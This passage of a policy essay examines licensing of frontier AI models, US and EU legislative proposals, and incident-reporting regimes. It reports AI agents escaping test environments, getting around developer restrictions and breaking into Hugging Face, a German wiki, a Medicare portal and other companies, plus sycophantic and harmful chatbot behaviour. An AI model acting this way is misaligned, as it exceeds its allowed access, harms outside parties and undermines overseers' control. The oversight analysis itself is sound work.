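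ESM3 nevertheless seems to fall outside the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Those rules apply only to general-purpose models, which the European Commission, in its guidelines, expects to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. Yet the Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences, which suggests that the legislators had models like ESM3 in mind.

Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training at about 10^24 operations, which is above the 10^23 that the guidelines set for a general-purpose model. They attribute that figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, but it probably belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of data. With the 771 billion tokens that they report, the smallest version would need:

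6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

The same calculation gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which is much closer to the reported figure. So the version anyone can download would probably fail the computing test as well as the language test.

Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose" and to issue new guidelines. Removing the language requirement from the guidelines would probably not be enough for the smallest version of ESM3. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls, or amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longest but is the best solution, because it would let the Commission consider how a model could help an attacker.

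### Capability and company size as triggers

A law could instead require a licence for any model that shows dangerous abilities in a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model. Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial in a laboratory. Such a law would cover a powerful model that took little computation to train and, with the right test, a protein model.

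Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs a licence. An eight-week trial is too expensive for this, so regulators would need a quick screening test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 50 are dangerous, and the screening test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. The regulator would then have to fully examine 140 models instead of 1,000, of which 45 would be dangerous and 95 harmless. The other five dangerous models would go on sale without a licence.

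Company size is easier to establish. The July version of FRONTIER placed extra duties on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The strictest duties applied to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Revenue and spending figures come from company accounts, and the thresholds would still cover a large developer that had found a cheaper way to train. But they would exclude a small biotechnology firm with a dangerous protein model and include a large company whose models were all harmless.

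A sensible law would make the screening tests mandatory for large developers, for anyone who trains with a great deal of computation, and for developers of any size who build models for sensitive fields such as virology. Only the models that those tests flagged would need a licence.

### What the applicant must show

A licensing law needs a standard for applicants to meet. The July version of FRONTIER, which did not create a licence for models, assessed the largest developers by whether their safeguards ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard is weak. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, because the expected harm would be $40 billion. A licensing law could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster, however useful the model was.

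To meet such a limit, a developer would have to submit evidence about its safeguards as well as test scores. If its model could find serious flaws in software, for example, the developer might show that it checks the identity of users who want this ability, that its filters withstand attempts to bypass them, and that the model would be hard to steal. The regulator could then try to defeat those safeguards itself.

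### Who does the testing

The regulator could test models with its own staff or license private companies to do it. The July version of FRONTIER would require the largest developers to hire private "independent verification organisations". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier draft, defends private verifiers on the ground that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the approach's flexibility, since verifiers would judge a developer's overall safety framework and Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

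Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess also choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. FRONTIER's July version addressed this by having the government license the verifiers and requiring an annual report on their independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on another proposal, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers.

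The government would need enough testers to keep up with submissions. If an agency has four teams and each examination takes a team six weeks, it can complete about 35 a year. If five developers each submit ten models or major updates that year, 15 will be left over. The proposal that the institute reviewed would let developers release their models if the agency missed its deadline, and the agency could not block a release even if it finished on time. Under a genuine licence, developers could not release a model until the agency decided, so a staff shortage would delay companies instead of exposing the public to unexamined models.

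### Conditions, new versions and suspension

A regulator can approve a model with conditions. It might allow only vetted security professionals to use the model for the first month, or forbid the developer from publishing the parameters. It could also require the developer to keep watching for misuse and to fix any safeguard that users learn to get around.

The licence also has to specify when a changed model needs new approval. The July version of FRONTIER added the computation used for substantial modifications to that used for the original training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the 10^26 threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. This rule would catch a long second round of training but not a change that takes little computation, such as removing the model's refusals or giving it access to a bank's computers. A better rule would require approval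 for any change that weakens a safeguard the regulator relied on, gives the model significant new access, or raises its score on a dangerous-capability test by more than an agreed margin. The developer could make other updates without approval and keep a record of them.

If a safeguard fails after release, the regulator can suspend the licence. It should have to give reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal. FRONTIER's July version had time limits that a licensing law could copy. A provisional order to halt a model would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the government newly determined that the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

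Suspending a license works well for a model on the developer's own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The regulator can control the distribution of such a model only before release, so it should demand stronger evidence.

### Approving a product or an operator

Drug approval and nuclear licensing are the usual comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for stated uses. The manufacturer runs trials in patients with the relevant disease and measures whether they recover and what side effects they suffer. Doctors may later prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the approval doesn't show that it works for those.

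This method would suit a chatbot sold only to advise patients on insulin doses. For a general-purpose assistant, it has the same problem as conformity assessment, because nobody can list all the uses to test.

Nuclear licensing depends more on the operator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines a reactor's design and whether the company that wants to run it has trained staff, adequate security and an emergency plan. Its inspectors work at the plant after it opens. The operator can make minor changes without permission but needs approval for those that significantly affect safety.

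Licensing the operator suits an open-ended model better because much of the danger depends on how the developer manages the model. An inspector can check who is able to copy the model's parameters or how quickly staff respond to signs of an attack, even though neither the inspector nor the developer knows everything users will ask. The licence could also cover testing before release. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an inspector might have noticed that their test environment had a route to the internet.

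Unlike an AI model, a nuclear reactor stays where its operator built it, and engineers understand its likely accidents much better than anyone understands those of a new model. Regulators should therefore license the operator and also approve each major new model separately, particularly if the developer plans to publish the parameters.

### Approval without a licensing law

The United States already has an informal version of licensing. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order included a statement that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company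 to withdraw them from public use.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that this made the voluntary system compulsory in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The government completed a framework for such reviews in August but did not publish it.

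The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to secret criteria. An administration could delay a release by a company it disliked while approving a rival's, or give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the government to publish its criteria and reasons and by letting developers challenge decisions in court.

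### Three proposals in Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Department of Energy before they went on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By early December 2026 three newer proposals were under discussion, but none had become law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

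| Proposal | Before release | Who tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revision by Representative Lori Trahan of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Independent verification organisations | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |

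The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, so the revision's position on state law is a considerable change. Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican co-author, has not formally joined the revision.

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect give a legal basis to what the administration already does.

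The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of development, which could rule out fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, wrote the proposal with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

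Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, evaluators might not start regular testing until September 2028. Developers could release several generations of models in that time.

### When a licence is worth the delay

The main argument for licensing is that some harm can't be undone. A court can order a developer to pay for stolen property, but money can't bring back people killed by an engineered virus, and no developer could pay for a disaster of that size.

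Licensing also delays useful models. If a model would bring society $2 billion in benefits a month, a three-month review costs $6 billion. A review that removes a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster prevents $10 billion of expected harm, which justifies the delay, but one that removes a 0.1% chance prevents only $1 billion, which does not. Licensing therefore makes sense for a small number of very capable models and would be wasteful for ordinary chatbots. If a model can repair software as well as attack it, the regulator can reduce the cost of the delay by giving security staff access during the review.

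Critics also worry that licences protect established companies. If an application costs $20 million, a developer that spends $10 billion on AI will hardly notice, but a start-up may have to give up. Exempting models without dangerous abilities would spare most start-ups, and the government could pay to test the remaining start-ups' models. Large developers do not always ask for strict rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that already has a licence has an incentive to support high fees for newcomers.

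Foreign open-weight models are a more serious problem. An American regulator can refuse to let a Chinese company sell a model in the United States, but it can't stop a criminal from downloading one. If a comparable foreign model appears six months after the American one, a licence requirement mainly delays criminals' access by six months. That delay can still be valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to repair flaws the model has found. It helps less against biological weapons, where defences may take years to build. Only an agreement between governments could restrict foreign releases as well.

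A regulator may approve a dangerous model because the tests missed something. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected them to play. Poor tests are a good reason not to treat a licence as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to release a model without one, since the same uncertainty would remain and nobody outside the company would have examined the model. The regulator can require a gradual release, starting with a few thousand users whom the developer watches closely.

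### Slow harms and the limits of a test

A licence can do little about harms that take years to appear. Take the assistant whose defect raised the share of users who became depressed in a year from 1% to 1.2%. To detect this before release, researchers would have to give the assistant to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another. For an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

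*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.012, so each group would need about 43,000 people. The trial would involve about 85,000 people for a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the trial ended. A harm like the translator's, which took two years to develop and has no agreed measure, would be even harder to detect.

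Even a trial that large would not show what happens once almost everyone uses the assistant. A call centre won't dismiss its staff because a few thousand people are testing a chatbot, and one more source of dull papers won't overwhelm arXiv's moderators. Refusing one developer a licence would also change little if four others already sold similar assistants.

The proposals mostly address other dangers. FRONTIER's July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Making a million people each slightly less capable wouldn't meet that definition.

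The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could help indirectly, by giving schools and employers longer to notice the effects of one generation of models before the next arrived. But the regulator would slow every use of AI, including beneficial ones, without knowing which harms it was preventing. A more modest condition would require licensed developers to give independent researchers access to data about long-term use, so they could look for these harms after release.

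## Incident reporting

A regulator that examines a model before release can test only for dangers somebody has thought of. Incident reporting can reveal others, because it requires companies to tell an authority when their systems do harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, justify it on the grounds that AI companies know more about their technology than governments do. Companies may be reluctant to admit serious failures, so a purely voluntary system would miss many of them.

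Incident reports can also give courts and supervisors evidence they lack. Suppose three hospitals report that the same assistant recommended ten times the correct dose of a children's painkiller. The AI Office can then ask whether the provider tested the assistant on dosing. If another family later sues, it can use the earlier reports to show that the fault was discoverable.

### Who has to report, and when

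The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and Article 55 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for providers that have signed it.

In the United States, the main reporting duties come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the EU and American definitions and deadlines, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists those in the Code.

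| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office if the provider also made the model inside | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
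| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |
| Code of Practice | The same, for signatories | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment | AI Office | No separate penalty |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
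| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the amended monitoring rules as in force with a grace period. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before the other high-risk rules apply.

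Article 55 already applies, but it doesn't specify how many days a provider has to report an incident, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could therefore take three weeks to report and argue that the delay was justified.

The laws also differ in how much a company must disclose. According to Arnold and Llerena, the American state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Signatories of the Code must describe the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, and keep the documents for five years. These documents would help a claimant who sues promptly, but the Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for ten years, and the provider may have deleted them before someone sues in the eighth year.

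### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

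The definition covers an incident *or* a malfunction, so a provider may have to report harm from a system that worked as intended, and no one has to find a defect first.

Many of the definition's other terms are vague, and industry has criticised them for it, according to DLA Piper (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025. The draft covers only Article 73, but the same definition applies to Article 55.

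The toddler's liver damage would count as serious harm to health, even though the father gave the overdose himself. Under the draft, an AI system's output can lead to harm through a human decision if the person used the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Serious harm to health also includes serious psychological conditions.

If a recruitment tool rejected qualified women because of their sex, that would also count as a reportable incident, since the draft includes serious violations of fundamental rights that affect many people. A single unfair rejection would not be enough. Covering these violations is a useful addition to product liability, which does not compensate for discrimination.

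The category for critical infrastructure covers only irreversible disruptions. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers for three days without seriously harming any patient, and engineers restored everything from backups, the provider probably wouldn't have to report the shutdown as an infrastructure disruption. If the agent permanently destroyed the patient records, the provider would have two days to report it.

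Some deaths may fall outside both of the EU AI Act's incident-reporting duties, which cover high-risk systems and models with systemic risk. Companionship is not on the high-risk list, and a small model normally presents no systemic risk. If a user killed himself after encouragement from a companion chatbot built on a small model, the chatbot's provider might have nothing to report under the Act.

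### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The breach did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, so Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably did not cover it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

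The case for reporting is reasonable. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance on general-purpose models counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. However, the guidance is not binding and the Code is voluntary. If the agents had reached personal data, data protection law might also have required a report. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that this duty depends on a security failure and applies even without a human attacker.

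A breach like the Hugging Face one could fall outside the AI Act if it involved only unreleased models. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI said an internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

American state law is narrower still. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

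Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met every requirement of that last category. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means to finish their task without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so that requirement is arguably met. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show because the damage was limited. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

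Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether its model deceived it. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures even if nobody has been hurt. That would be a better trigger, because a company can recognise that a model has left its test environment long before it understands why.

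### Harms without an event

Reporting deadlines run from the day a company learns of an incident. The translator handed his decisions to an assistant gradually, so there was no such day in his case. The provider could see that he approved most suggestions within seconds, but it could not tell when he stopped being able to decide for himself, and none of the outcomes listed in Article 3(49) had occurred.

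Sidhu and colleagues add that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, so authorities would have to rely on reports from the people affected. But people seldom notice that an assistant flatters them, and a student who never learned fractions may blame herself rather than the assistant.

It is also unclear how to count harm when one model affects many people. If a defect causes 2,000 extra cases of depression among a million users, that could count as one incident or 2,000. The provider might not report any of them, since each looks like the 10,000 cases that would have happened anyway.

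### Finding a pattern in single reports

Drug regulators have a way to detect harms that nobody can recognise in a single case. A doctor whose patient becomes confused after taking a new drug usually can't tell whether the drug was responsible, but she can report her suspicion. EudraVigilance, the EU's database, collects such reports from across Europe, and analysts look for drugs that appear unusually often with a particular symptom.

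One of their measures is the proportional reporting ratio. To use it for chatbots, an analyst would sort reports about them into four groups:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 50 | *d* = 4,950 | 5,000 |

The ratio compares the share of reports that concern delusions in each row:

[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (20/200) / (50/5,000) = 10% / 1% = 10

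The share of reports that involve delusions is therefore ten times as high for this chatbot as for the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This chatbot would easily meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test suggests that the difference is not random.

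The method can work even when people report only a small fraction of cases. If they reported one in twenty cases of every kind for every chatbot, the underreporting would cancel out and the ratio would still be about 10.

### What the ratio cannot show

A high ratio doesn't prove that the chatbot caused any delusions. People who already have delusions may prefer it, perhaps because it is more likely to discuss them. Publicity can also raise the ratio by prompting reports. If 10 of the 20 people reported only because they saw a television programme about the chatbot, the ratio without them would be about 5.

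The ratio also does not show how common delusions are among users, because the formula uses only report counts. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users and all the others together have 10 million. The chatbot then has 0.2 reports of delusions per million users, and the others have 5. Its reported rate is 25 times lower, even though its ratio is 10.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a problem. If a billing error led another 800 of the chatbot's users to complain, delusions would make up 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2 even though the same number of people had delusions.

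Single reports are best at revealing rare and striking harms, and much worse at revealing a small increase in something common. If depression rose from 1% to 1.2% of users, for example, reports would be unlikely to show it, because hardly anyone would think to report an ordinary case of depression as an AI incident. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because a randomised trial showed the increased risk.

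Nobody could reliably calculate the ratio for chatbots today. Public databases of AI incidents contain only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), and some take their cases from news articles. Sidhu and colleagues also find no standard way to classify AI incidents, so one database might file a delusion under mental health and another under misinformation. Regulators would need a single database with fixed categories, open to doctors, teachers and users as well as providers. Each report should include the date, so the provider could work out which version of the model was running.

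### Looking for gradual harm

The simplest improvement would be to make providers publish usage figures. An authority that knew how many people used each chatbot, how old they were and how long they spent on it could calculate rates from incident reports. It could also see changes that nobody had reported, such as a doubling in the number of 13-year-olds who talk to a companion app for more than four hours a day. Heavy use is not harm in itself, but researchers could use it to decide where to look for harm.

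Regular surveys could find changes that people never report. If the share of adults who can't make ordinary decisions without an assistant rose from 10% to 13%, two surveys of about 1,800 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by the formula used earlier for a trial before release. The surveys should include a short task without AI, because people like the translator would say they were managing well.

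A survey of this kind would show that people had changed but not that assistants were the cause. Researchers would learn more by following the same people for several years and recording how each one used AI. They could then check whether heavy users lost skills faster than light users who had started at the same level, though this evidence would still be less convincing than a randomised trial.

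For such studies, researchers need data that only providers hold. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, and a similar right could cover the largest assistants. With users' consent, outside researchers could link several years of conversations to the same users' survey answers. Because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, the researchers should work in a secure facility and take away only statistics.

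### Near misses

Aviation regulators also collect reports of mistakes that caused no accident. Since 1976, the American space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. If a pilot unintentionally descends to the wrong height and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. NASA removes the pilot's name before it shares the report. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

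Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. GovAI recommends requiring near-miss reports, including for models that a company is still training, testing or using internally, and having independent investigators examine the most serious near misses. An agent that escaped from a test environment but stopped before it entered anyone else's systems would be a clear near miss. OpenAI's models had left their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, and a report on one of those escapes could have warned other developers to check their own test environments.

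For gradual harm, the nearest equivalent to a near miss is a worrying internal test result. Suppose a provider tests an update and finds that the new model agrees with users' mistakes twice as often as the old one. The provider could report the result before release, when no user has come to depend on the flattery.

GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. A company deserves less protection than a pilot because it may profit from a feature that harms its users, while a pilot who makes a mistake risks her own life. A safe harbour could reasonably reduce the fine for a first mistake, but it should not cover a problem the company already knew about or take away a victim's right to compensation.

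### Too few reports, or too many

Companies have been slow to report incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked about it. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

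A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face announced it. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, discovered that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI then filed a report with the EU. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Authorities should therefore accept reports from victims and researchers, and not depend on the provider.

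A broad duty could produce more reports than the AI Office can assess. If 30 providers each sent 100 near misses a week and each report took two hours to assess, the Office would need 150 people just for this work, more than twice the current staff of its two main units for supervising these models. Serious warnings could get lost among trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice in urgent cases, provide the details once they have dealt with the problem, and cover other cases in periodic reports. Companies could combine similar minor events, such as a thousand failed attempts to get past the same filter, in one report.

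### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

Companies may also hold back because an injured person could use their reports in court. The Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a report can still damage the company's case. If a provider writes that it had known about dosing errors for six months, for example, a claimant can ask a court to order disclosure of the report under the Product Liability Directive.

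The first report is particularly risky because the company has to write it before it knows much. In *Four clocks, one incident*, Chatzitheodorou warns that a single incident, for example one involving software used with medical devices, can now start four separate EU deadlines, and that people may judge every later statement against the first filing. A cautious lawyer will therefore keep the first report as short and vague as the law allows, which makes it less useful to the authority.

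American aviation law offers a sensible compromise. Claimants seeking damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the cause of an accident, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would keep a company's analysis of its own mistakes out of court but let claimants use the chat records, test results and internal warnings. The father could still prove what the assistant told him and what its provider knew, and the provider's engineers could write frankly about why it happened.
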